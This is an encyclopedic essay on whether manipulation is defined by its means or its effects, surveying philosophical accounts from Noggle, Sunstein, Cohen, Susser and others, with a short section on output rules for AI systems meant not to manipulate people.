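# Whether manipulation is defined by the means of influence or by its effects on the target

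## The question and the terms it needs

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that falls between reasoning with them and forcing them. Guilt trips, flattery and misdirection are familiar examples. Philosophers disagree about whether such an influence is manipulative because of the way it works on a person, the attitude of whoever exerts it, or the result for its target. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the first recorded English use of the word in this psychological sense to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning only to the 1970s.

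The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, illustrates manipulation with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. He could exaggerate the advantages of X and play down those of Y, make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag her until she gives in. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she will lean on his, which people now call gaslighting, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y. The full list has ten tactics, but not all of them are indisputably manipulative. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, making Tonya feel guilty about preferring it may not be manipulative.

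All of this is ordinary manipulation, the kind that happens in families and shops. Debates about free will also use the word for something much more drastic, in which a neuroscientist or a supernatural being reprograms most of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation. Philosophers who think free will is incompatible with determinism argue that living in a deterministic universe would be like being the victim of such reprogramming. There is a similar division in that debate, where De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare views that focus on the manipulator with views that focus on the bypassing of the victim's own capacities. The dispute over means and effects is about manipulators like Irving, who can't reprogram Tonya and needs her to decide in his favour herself.

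### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving them reasons and evidence to weigh. Coercion, as Sunstein uses the term in *Manipulation*, involves the threat or use of force, and it is usually blunt and open, as when a thief says "your money or your life." Irving's tactics fit neither description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an early example of influence between the two from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. In it, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse it, but he would find that awkward and difficult, so he takes it to stay on good terms.

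Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion makes the category far too broad. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Both are attempts to influence someone by something other than argument, but hardly anyone would normally call either of them manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that a purely negative definition depends on the notions of coercion and persuasion, which are not well understood either. They call the task of separating manipulation from related forms of influence the demarcation problem. The task is difficult because many features that seem distinctive of manipulation, such as a loss of autonomy or damage to the target's interests, also occur in coercion.

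Cohen adds deception as a third reference point, so the middle ground is not a simple line from gentle to forceful. Irving's tactics fall at different places among the three. Exaggeration is close to deception, while sulking is closer to coercion because it penalizes Tonya for her choice and need not mislead her.

The word "manipulation" also has a use that hardly concerns anyone's state of mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a case by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him down. Smith climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down and bring him back, asking the clinic to keep him overnight. The officer admits him. Smith gave the police a false belief, but the officer knew his plan and admitted him because Smith had made refusal impractical. Noggle calls what Smith did to the police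 psychological manipulation and what he did to the officer situational manipulation, a category in which he also includes gerrymandering. It is unsettled whether the two are one phenomenon. The debate over means and effects is mostly about psychological manipulation, which involves something in the target's mind that a critic can call a fault.

### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) is easy to confuse with the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates them but notes that an answer to the first limits the possible answers to the second, since explaining what is wrong with manipulation requires some idea of what it is.

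A definition of manipulation can severely limit which moral claims about it are plausible. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is wrong whatever the consequences, then it is wrong to smile at a clerk or wear a good suit to an interview. Few people will accept that, so either the definition or the moral claim has to change. Cohen's moral conclusion also depends on his definition. He counts much of the tact that keeps social life running as manipulation, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Someone who reserves the word for guilt trips and gaslighting will find that conclusion bizarre, but the two of them may disagree less about morals than about which cases count as manipulation.

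Most philosophers do not define manipulation as wrongful influence. They treat what it is and whether it is wrong as separate questions. People often criticise social media by calling it manipulative, and Jongepier and Klenk, following the philosopher Allen Wood, point out that this sounds like an explanation of what is wrong with it. If "manipulative" just meant "influencing wrongly", the explanation would lose much of its force. Sunstein also prefers to define manipulation before judging it, and observes that a person might manipulate a spouse to reduce a serious risk to the spouse's health. If the definition leaves wrongness open, such an act could still be judged a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong to some extent although other considerations may outweigh the wrong.

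Neither question is close to settled. Noggle and Cohen each published a book-length theory in 2025, and De Marco and Davies (2026), in *Manipulation*, announced two issues of the *Journal of Practical Ethics* on the disagreement. Noggle and Cohen introduce their views and reply to each other in one issue, and four more philosophers comment in the other, planned for March 2027.

### Means, attitudes and effects

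A critic might object to Irving's guilt trip because it works by stirring up guilt that Tonya has no reason to feel. That objection leads to a means-based account, which defines manipulation by how an influence works on the target. Another critic might object that Irving wants his way and does not much care whether the guilt is deserved. This leads to an influencer-based account, which defines manipulation by the influencer's aims or carelessness. A third critic might object that Tonya ends up doing something she would not otherwise have chosen or something that is bad for her. An effect-based account defines manipulation by its effect on the target's choices or interests.

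Definitions of manipulation can also be sorted into outcome views, process views and norm views, as Jongepier and Klenk do. A norm view treats manipulation as the breach of some standard. Such views can focus on either the target or the influencer, because the standard may apply to the target's beliefs and emotions (is this guilt appropriate?) or to the influencer's conduct (did Irving care whether it was?). Being manipulated can also be analysed separately from manipulating. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* analyses being manipulated, and defends the view that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions of its own, which would mean that someone can be manipulated without there being a manipulator in the usual sense.

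"Means" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Consider a surgeon who tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear this than when they hear that 10 per cent die, although the two figures carry the same information. The means of influence could be the sentence itself, or more generally the words or display that the surgeon produced. It could also be the psychological process through which the sentence worked, here a framing effect, the tendency to respond differently to the same facts when they are described differently. Or it could be the mental state that the sentence produced before the patient decided, in this case feeling safer about the operation than she would have on hearing the other figure. Her choice comes after that, and any effect of the operation on her health comes later still.

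Two cases can involve the same means on one of these readings and different means on another. The same sentence may take a different route in a listener who automatically turns survival rates into death rates, and for whom it is plain information. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet and a politician's scare story may both work through fear, but the fear of smoking may be proportionate to the danger and the other fear may not. So the claim that manipulation "lies in the means" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the words, the route or the resulting state of mind makes the influence manipulative.

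The state of mind matters most for the dispute because it is already an effect of the surgeon's words. Jongepier and Klenk count the beliefs, emotions and desires that a manipulated person forms among the direct outcomes of manipulation, and the votes, purchases and other damage that may follow among the indirect ones. In 1996, Noggle proposed defining manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. This definition could reasonably be classed under means, since the faulty mental state is used to change the person's choice, or under effects, since the influence was meant to produce that state.

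The two camps are therefore closer than their labels make them seem. Much of their disagreement is about how far to follow one causal chain, which runs from the words used, through the way they influence the target, to her state of mind, her choice and her interests. There is still a real difference between those who stop at her state of mind and those who insist on also considering what she chose or how she fared. A definition can also mention an effect without requiring it to occur. Noggle's definition requires only an attempt, so Irving may have acted manipulatively even if Tonya dismisses the guilt and does Y.

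### Rules about what may be said

The choice of definition matters in practice to anyone who builds a system that talks to people and wants it not to manipulate them. The obvious tool is an output rule, which limits what the system may say or show and which someone can check from the output alone, without observing the person who receives it. "Say nothing false" is an output rule because checking it takes some knowledge of the world but no knowledge of the listener.

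An output rule can fail in two ways. One is to be unsound, which means that it permits some manipulation. The rule "Say nothing false" is unsound. In one of Sunstein's opening examples, a father who wants his adult child to visit mentions that he raised the child for years, that it was not always much fun, and that he may not live much longer. All of this could be true, and it is still a fair example of a guilt trip. Sunstein also describes a seller who offers an airline ticket for "just $199" without mentioning the fees that bring the total to $299. The price is accurate before fees, but the buyer comes away with a false belief about the total.

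A rule is complete if it permits everything that is non-manipulative, and "say nothing false" fails this test too. A man who lived in a mental hospital used to visit Sunstein's father and hand him a large cheque, sincerely saying that he had the funds to cover it. He was wrong, but he was not lying, and it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation. The rule would still forbid his remark, along with any other honest mistake, such as telling someone the wrong train time.

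Let P be the set of outputs that a rule permits and N the set of non-manipulative outputs. The rule is sound if P lies inside N and complete if N lies inside P. A full specification is both, so P = N. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a rule that permits everything is complete, though useless. Even a rule that permits only silence may not be sound, because Cohen includes ignoring a person and keeping someone in the dark among the forms of manipulation. A rule that is not a full specification may still be useful as a proxy, which tends to agree with the property it stands for. "Say nothing false" may be such a proxy, because lying is a common way to manipulate.

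Whether a rule is sound or complete depends on what counts as manipulation, and people who study AI systems have not agreed on that either. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) offered a definition that does not require intent, but acknowledged that it may be too broad because it covers jokes that work by briefly planting a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) noted that a definition that includes intent needs some way to measure it, while one without intent risks covering too much. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion largely by how the influence works, with manipulation often operating covertly and bypassing a person's scrutiny.

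A rule that allows the surgeon's sentence may be unsound if exploiting a framing effect is enough for manipulation. But if manipulation has to leave the patient worse off, and the operation saves her life, the sentence is no objection to the rule. The practical question is whether any output rule could fully specify non-manipulation or only serve as a proxy for it.

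## Manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason

Many philosophers think an influence is manipulative because of what it does to the target's reasoning. It may bypass reason, changing what the target does without engaging their capacity to deliberate, or subvert reason, engaging that capacity but making it work badly. Both ideas lead to means-based accounts because they concern how an influence affects a decision and leave open whether the decision turns out well.

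The best argument for this approach is that a single idea separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work later. She can argue that customers shop later on long summer days, so the staff would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. If that fails, she can threaten to sack them or even hold a gun to their heads. The threats take away the staff's choice, while the argument and the pay do not, but in every case the staff understand their situation and decide accordingly. Even a threat works only on someone who can see that giving in is sensible. But if the manager has no authority to sack anyone, or the gun is fake, the staff are reasoning from false beliefs that she gave them, and she has interfered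 with the reasoning itself.

The approach also explains why manipulation seems to violate autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgment. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, an influence that bypasses this reflection threatens it. But *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) groups manipulation with lies and paternalistic coercion, on the ground that all of them deprive people of agency and fail to respect their autonomy. Anyone who defines manipulation this way must therefore explain what it does to reasoning that coercion does not. The strictest answer is that the target's reasoning plays no part, and later answers set a weaker condition.

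### Influence that skips deliberation

Subliminal advertising is the standard example. Imagine that the words "Drink Coke" flash on a cinema screen too quickly for anyone to notice, and send people to the counter without any thought about whether they want a drink. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, as popularly pictured, would work in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the popular picture almost certainly exaggerates the power of all these techniques. The examples are still useful because almost everyone would readily call an influence manipulation if it did work like this.

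In papers from 2007 and 2014, the philosopher Eric Cave describes a more ordinary way of bypassing reason. He distinguishes concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from unconscious "non-concern motives", and he defines motive manipulation as influence that engages the unconscious motives. For example, a salesman might stir a customer's unconscious wish for his dead father's approval. Cave's account also covers "quasi-hypnotic techniques" and "crude behavioral conditioning".

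This is much too narrow as a definition of manipulation in general, and Cave does not offer it as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's capacity to deliberate. When Irving exaggerates the advantages of X, he needs her to compare X with Y and act on the comparison. When he lets her know that he will sulk, he needs her to think about what his sulking would be like. Even the guilt trip works only if she treats the guilt as something to act on. If manipulation required complete bypassing, Irving would not be manipulating Tonya at all.

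### Hidden influence

A weaker requirement is that the target does not notice the influence. She may deliberate carefully, but something she does not know about affects the result. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version of this view in 1981. One of his conditions for A to manipulate B, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum quote it, is that B "either has no knowledge of, or does not understand" how A affects B's choices. In 2005 Alan Strudler held that changing another person's behaviour is manipulation if the method works "only because the person is unaware" of it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making".

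Their argument depends on what happens when someone notices an influence. Once Tonya knows that Irving is trying to get her to do X, his effort becomes one more fact for her to weigh. She can discount it, resist it or go along with it, and in each case she can explain to herself why she acted. If she does not know, she thinks the decision is entirely her own, although his plan has shaped it. On this view, manipulation depends on the target's awareness rather than her rationality, so someone can influence Tonya irrationally without manipulating her, and can manipulate her even though she decides rationally.

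Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends tempt her by putting the finest martinis in front of her. In another, different friends know that she worries about her weight, and they share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, without telling her why. The three hold that the friends with the martinis do not manipulate her and the friends with the articles do, even though the articles lead her to a decision she herself thinks is better. Many people will disagree, because the articles are relevant to her choice and she is unaware only of why they appeared.

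The account can't cover every influence that people fail to notice, because people notice very few of the things that affect their choices. Sunstein therefore asks what has to be disclosed, and whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychological mechanism that makes them effective. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct, and that a hidden influence is one that defeats those assumptions. An ordinary smoker can guess that health officials want him to stop, and that the picture is there to inform and disgust him. But if it came out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the public could rightly feel manipulated. The picture is the same in both cases, so whether it manipulates smokers depends on who arranged for it and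 what smokers assume about that.

A more familiar problem is that some manipulation is obvious to its target. Nagging works only if the target notices it, and the targets of peer pressure and guilt trips usually know what is going on. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that open guilt trips are not manipulation. They argue that when someone knows another person is trying to make her feel guilty, the other person has coerced her if she cannot resist, and bad reasons have moved her if she can resist but doesn't. They say the same about the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of an employee who openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion.

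This position is consistent, but it stretches the categories of coercion and persuasion a long way. The employee makes no threat, so it is odd to call his conduct coercion if his colleague can't resist it, and it is just as odd to group it with ordinary persuasion if she can. The argument also assumes that anyone who notices an influence understands it. Tonya may see that Irving wants her to feel guilty and still not see that she has nothing to feel guilty about. Ware's words "does not understand" could be read broadly enough to cover her, but then her mistake about the guilt would be the important thing, and it would hardly matter whether Irving's influence was hidden.

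Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a counterexample like nagging. Jongepier and Klenk describe the usual approach in this literature as the method of cases, in which philosophers propose conditions for manipulation and test them against their intuitions about real or imagined examples. They observe that intuitions may vary between times and places, and that published ones may reflect the habits of philosophers from Western, educated and rich societies. A theorist can reasonably reject a common intuition if the theory explains enough of the others. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips make up a large part of what people ordinarily call manipulation, and excluding all of them is a serious drawback in a definition.

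Other philosophers try to include these cases by allowing the influence to be open as long as the intent behind it is hidden. Someone who notices an influence but mistakes its purpose may see no need to scrutinise it. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while he plans to destroy him, and it fits Irving if he poses as an impartial adviser while exaggerating the advantages of X. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the teenager's intention is obvious. Gregory Whitfield sets a weaker condition, requiring only methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions, so plausible deniability is enough. But the teenager has no plausible deniability either, and the nagging can succeed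 without it.

Disclosure does not always end manipulation. Sunstein (2015), in a draft of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, imagines a cinema chain that announces that its previews will be full of subliminal advertisements. The audience would know about the attempt to influence them, but Sunstein thinks they could still fairly object. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that each message remains hidden even though the campaign is public. That reply seems right about this case, but it does not apply to nagging, where nothing is hidden.

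### Non-rational influence

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz writes that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". His account does not mention secrecy. Sunstein points out that the idea of perverting a choice needs further definition. One natural reading is that manipulation adds something other than reasons to the target's deliberation. On that reading, Irving's guilt trip is manipulative even if Tonya knows exactly what he is doing, because the guilt pushes her towards X without being a reason to do X.

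That deals with open guilt trips, but it also makes much innocent influence manipulative. A smoker may learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung. If it makes him quit, it does so by frightening or disgusting him, and the same could be true of a film about the dangers of texting while driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby on such cases, says they are not obviously manipulative. It adds that much moral persuasion works partly through feeling. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being on the receiving end of an action, and this may move that person more by how it feels than by any new fact.

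Cohen's example of dressing smartly for an interview is a plainer counterexample. One day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is usually like, so a good suit seems to be a non-rational influence, though hardly a manipulative one. One could call this manipulation and add that it is harmless. But then one would have to explain how harmless manipulation differs from the kind people object to, which is what most people wanted the definition to explain.

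A better repair is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. If apt emotions count as rational, the lung photograph can be a form of rational persuasion. But someone still has to say which appeals to emotion are apt. That is very close to asking which of them are manipulative, so the distinction between rational and non-rational influence has not answered the original question. (Noggle's account of faulty mental states tries to answer it directly.)

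Whether an appeal is apt may also depend on who receives it. Some smokers underestimate the dangers of smoking, and a frightening picture may usefully correct their view. The same picture would make a smoker's view of his risk less accurate if he were already more frightened than the evidence justifies. Someone who looks only at the picture cannot know which of these effects it will have, because that depends on who sees it.

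### Insufficient reflection and deliberation

Sunstein also contrasts manipulation with deliberation, but he makes the contrast a matter of degree. In the published version of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he counts a statement or action as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

Sunstein explains in the draft that without the word "sufficiently," the definition might cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of same-sex couples. With the word, an influence may be more or less manipulative. Subliminal advertising tries to avoid deliberation altogether, while a slanted description leaves some room for it. Sunstein also treats the standard as objective. It depends on whether the influencer has in fact engaged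 a person's deliberation sufficiently, whatever the person believes about it.

Sunstein connects the definition with a common distinction in psychology between System 1, which is automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slower and more reflective. Manipulators often aim at System 1 and try to keep System 2 out of the decision. For example, officials might announce that people who do not do X will triple their chance of dying from heart disease. If the chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the announcement is true, but an increase of 2 in 100,000 might not trouble anyone who saw it written that way. He thinks it is reasonable to call the "triple" version manipulative, at least mildly, although it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

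Some of Sunstein's other verdicts are harder to derive from his definition. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain. A government might exploit it by telling households how much they lose when they waste energy, and Sunstein is inclined to think this is not manipulative, because people can still assess the overall effect. Banks exploited it when they told customers to "STAY PROTECTED" by signing up for costly overdraft programmes, and he thinks these customers could reasonably complain of manipulation. He cites the evident effort to cause alarm, but also the banks' self-interest and the cost to customers. Self-interest and cost may be good grounds for objecting, but neither shows that bank customers deliberate less than householders who read about wasted energy.

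Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object to the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition because it involves a judgment about how much an influencer ought to engage someone's deliberation. Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation may be justified to stop a kidnapping. But if the police were right to influence the kidnapper as they did, the objection goes, they engaged his deliberation as much as they should have, and so did not manipulate him on Sunstein's definition. Sunstein had already blocked this inference in a footnote to his draft, where he says that "sufficiently" concerns the degree of reflection, not justification. This removes the contradiction, but the reader must still decide how much reflection is enough, and choosing a mortgage presumably requires more than choosing a sandwich.

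Another objection is that deliberation is sometimes out of place. Barnhill (2016), commenting on Sunstein's article, questions his definition and discusses the manipulation of responses that properly involve no deliberation. Immediate attraction to a food or a person is a plausible example. If a friend used vivid pictures or unpleasant associations to put someone off a person she was attracted to, that might well be manipulation. But if nobody needs to deliberate about such an attraction, it is hard to say that the target's deliberation fell short. Sunstein credits Barnhill with the point and acknowledges that such cases suggest his definition does not cover all manipulation.

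Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, has since described manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Applying this definition no longer requires deciding how much deliberation is enough, but it does require some view of what it means to respect that capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is adequate for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes.

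The graphic cigarette warning is Sunstein's most important example for the dispute between means and effects, because in the draft he asks what people understand after seeing it instead of trying to settle the matter from the warning alone. If much of the population understands the risks better, there is a good argument that the warning is not manipulative. If not, the lives it saves might still justify it, but that is a separate defence. In another footnote Sunstein adds that a single advertising campaign may manipulate some people and not others, because it affects little more than System 1 in some of them and makes others think. His definition is about how an influence works, and that can differ between two people who see the same advertisement.

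### Influence that makes deliberation worse

Someone can deliberate at length and still deliberate badly, as Othello does because of what Iago gives him to think about. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some types of it, involves the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This handles the lung photograph better than Raz's formula did. If fear makes a smoker give proper weight to a danger he had been ignoring, his deliberation has improved. The interview suit is less clear. It might make an interviewer judge slightly worse, or make no difference because interviewers expect a suit and discount it.

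Massimo Renzo (2025), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a manipulator deliberately exploits "our capacity to exercise our practical agency" to make us respond less well to the reasons we have. He thereby abandons the idea that manipulation goes around reason. Practical agency is, roughly, the ability to work out what to do and act on it. Irving's guilt trip illustrates how someone could exploit that ability. It works because Tonya treats having wronged someone as a reason to make amends, and it would fail against a person with no conscience. Irving uses her responsiveness to reasons to make her respond to a reason she does not have.

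On Renzo's view, a person can fall short either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. He can therefore recognise manipulation that leads to a good decision. For example, taking the drug may have been best for the patient's health, but he took it to stay on good terms with his doctor. If the doctor deliberately brought this about, Renzo has grounds for calling it manipulation without claiming that the patient was harmed. Gorin holds a related view but denies that manipulation has to bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

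Nagging is still a hard case for Hanna and Renzo. A parent who buys the phone to get some peace may be deliberating quite well, since the nagging will stop and peace is worth having. Cases like this lead some philosophers to think that pressure can be a form of manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers distinguish objective, subjective, moral, prudential and several other kinds of reason, and that accounts of manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason are difficult to evaluate until someone specifies which of these manipulation interferes with. Suppose a patient wrongly believes that she has a dangerous allergy to the drug she needs, and her doctor gets her to take it by talking movingly about her children. Her beliefs gave her a strong subjective reason to refuse, so her deliberation became worse by that standard when the doctor led her to set aside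 what was, as far as she knew, a mortal danger. But the facts gave her a strong objective reason to take the drug, and her deliberation arguably became better by that standard because the doctor brought her closer to acting on it.

Both standards have problems. If the reasons that count are those a person has in light of her own beliefs, a manipulator could plant a false belief and let her reason correctly from it. Othello would then have little to complain about once he believed Iago. An objective standard, which Hanna favours when he discusses what makes a reason bad, avoids this result. But it makes it easier to excuse someone who plays on a person's feelings to get past an honest belief that turns out to be false. The patient might reasonably feel manipulated even after learning that she never had an allergy.

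Applying either standard requires facts about the target. Suppose officials choose alarming words and say that failing to do X will triple the risk of death from heart disease. Alarm would be out of proportion for a listener whose risk is 1 in 100,000, but appropriate for a seriously ill listener whose risk would rise from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10. By the objective standard, the same true statement may therefore worsen the first listener's deliberation and improve the second's. By the subjective standard, its effect on their deliberation also depends on what each listener already believes about her risk and how much she minds it compared with the trouble of doing X. Someone who checked only the statement's wording could not tell whose deliberation it would worsen.

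## Manipulation as causing mistakes or applying pressure

Othello thinks hard before he kills his wife, Desdemona, but Iago has led him to believe falsely that she is having an affair with Cassio, to brood over trivial evidence of it, and to rage at her. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation in terms of such failures. He pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as levers that another person can move. On his account, each kind of state has its own norms or ideals, and to act manipulatively is to try to move someone's states of mind further from them than they already are.

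### Standards for beliefs, attention and emotions

The standard for a belief is truth. Iago knows that Desdemona is faithful but wants Othello to believe she isn't, so he is trying to give Othello a belief that fails that standard. Noggle counts lying as a form of manipulation, but he reads Iago as succeeding through insinuation, without lying outright.

The standard for attention is that someone making a decision should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to that decision. Othello would normally have ignored the fact that Desdemona's handkerchief was in Cassio's possession, but after Iago's hints he takes it as evidence of her infidelity. The same standard covers omissions, such as a charity collector's failure to mention that a very high percentage of the donations goes to overheads and large salaries.

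Emotions have more complicated standards, because fear, shame and anger each fit different situations. Othello's jealousy is inappropriate because it rests on a false belief, but an emotion can also be out of place when the belief behind it is true. In Noggle's example, Jill is anxious because her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs, hoping that the anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her anxiety is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Noggle adopts the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions direct attention, and he holds that they should direct it to what matters in the situation.

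These standards help with a problem for the accounts based on reasoning. Once Othello believes in the affair, he may respond sensibly to the reasons he thinks he has. Noggle can still say what is wrong with Othello, because the belief and the jealousy are themselves faulty.

The account also explains why a technique that is manipulative in one case can be innocent in another. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. A psychologist might use conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs about what she has reason to do. Neither is reasoning with anyone, but Noggle denies that either is a manipulator, because both are trying to bring a state of mind closer to its ideal. He concludes that no list of inherently manipulative techniques could define manipulation. If he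 is right, a rule banning vivid appeals to pity would forbid some legitimate moral persuasion.

Claudia Mills proposed a similar view in 1995. On her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator influences the target by "offering her bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. The manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it moves the target. Gorin objects that good reasons can serve as levers too. Mills and Noggle largely agree about the manipulation of beliefs, but they differ over cases in which nobody offers a reason. In the Bible, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. This gives Christ no argument for eating, but it may strengthen his desire to eat. Noggle can count the temptation as manipulation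 because he also has a standard for desires, which is that a person should most want to do what she believes she has most reason to do.

### Whose standard counts

Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, and whether a fact is relevant to a decision. Noggle's definition therefore has to specify whose view counts. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's standard and the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. By that standard, Irving acts manipulatively if he tries to make Tonya feel guiltier than he thinks she should.

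One of Noggle's arguments is an analogy with lying. Whether a person is lying depends on whether he believes what he says, not on whether it is true. Similarly, if Desdemona had been having an affair without Iago's knowledge, Othello's belief would have been true and his jealousy perhaps warranted, but it would be very odd to say that Iago had therefore not acted manipulatively. Noggle's other argument is the practical one that it makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they can't tell when they are doing it. Irving may not know how much guilt Tonya really ought to feel, or how much she thinks she ought to feel, but he does know how much he thinks she ought to feel.

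This choice implies that someone who spreads errors he sincerely believes is not a manipulator. Noggle says that a racist who tries to stir up racial fears is not acting manipulatively if he thinks the fears are justified. He says the same about an advertiser who believes in his own advertisements, comparing him to an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat and so is not lying. Noggle does not mean this as an excuse, and he argues that racist beliefs can be so indefensible that a sincere racist may be worse than a cynic who only pretends to share them. But even if the two gave the same speech, only the cynic would be a manipulator.

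The zealot is exempt only if he believes in the evidence and the feelings he uses to win people over, as well as in his conclusion. Suppose a man honestly believes that a factory is poisoning his town, and he makes up a death toll to alarm his neighbours. He thinks their alarm would be appropriate, but he knows the death toll is false, so he is trying to give them a belief that is faulty by his own standard. Both Noggle and Mills can call this manipulation.

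Other philosophers, including Hanna according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefer an objective standard, on which it is manipulative to introduce a state of mind that is in fact faulty, even if the influencer is as sincere as the zealot. This fits his listeners' complaint, since their fear is just as misplaced whether or not he shares it. But the standard may also count honest mistakes as manipulation, including the remark of the man who sincerely thought he had the funds to cover his cheque. A defender could add that the influencer must have been careless about the truth. That seems sensible, but it makes manipulation depend partly on the influencer's attitude, so the faulty state is no longer enough. Barnhill, whose own definition adds a clause about the target's self-interest, thinks that people use the word inconsistently on this point. She may well be right, since both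 verdicts on the zealot are plausible.

Using the influencer's standard makes manipulation hard to detect from outside. Noggle points out that if Smith makes Jones angry, an observer can't tell whether this was manipulation without knowing how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle also describes a dinner attended by two rivals for a third person's affection. One rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that the other, a noted chemist, will start ruminating about it and annoy their companion. The finding is relevant to the chemist's work and he might be grateful to hear about it, so someone who read only a transcript of the remark would have no reason to suspect manipulation.

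### Manipulation as pressure

Nagging and peer pressure do not seem to depend on any faulty state of mind. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging and buys a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions, and may know exactly what the teenager is doing. To account for such cases, several philosophers have proposed that manipulation can be a kind of pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and King hold that when a patient takes a drug just to avoid upsetting his doctor, the doctor has put him under this kind of pressure, which falls between persuasion and coercion.

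The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1992 paper in which Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe when influence becomes manipulative. They say this happens when the influencer's main aim is no longer to convince the other person, B, in good faith, but to obtain B's assent by putting calculated pressure on "the manipulable features of B's motivational system". They distinguish this from coercion, in which the incentive is so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it.

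Cohen doubts that degrees of pressure can mark these boundaries. He imagines a gang member who threatens to beat someone up unless they hand over their shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers a million dollars for the same shoes. The offer may be much harder to resist, but people would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. Many other cases of manipulation involve no pressure, such as mentioning an option first because people tend to choose whatever comes first. Most of the philosophers who write about pressure can accept this second point, since they claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate someone.

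If there are two ways to manipulate people, a definition can list both. In 1978 Rudinow first proposed that manipulation is an attempt to influence someone "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final version mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. The word "supposed" means that the manipulator has to think the weakness is there, so Rudinow's definition, like Noggle's, depends partly on what the influencer believes.

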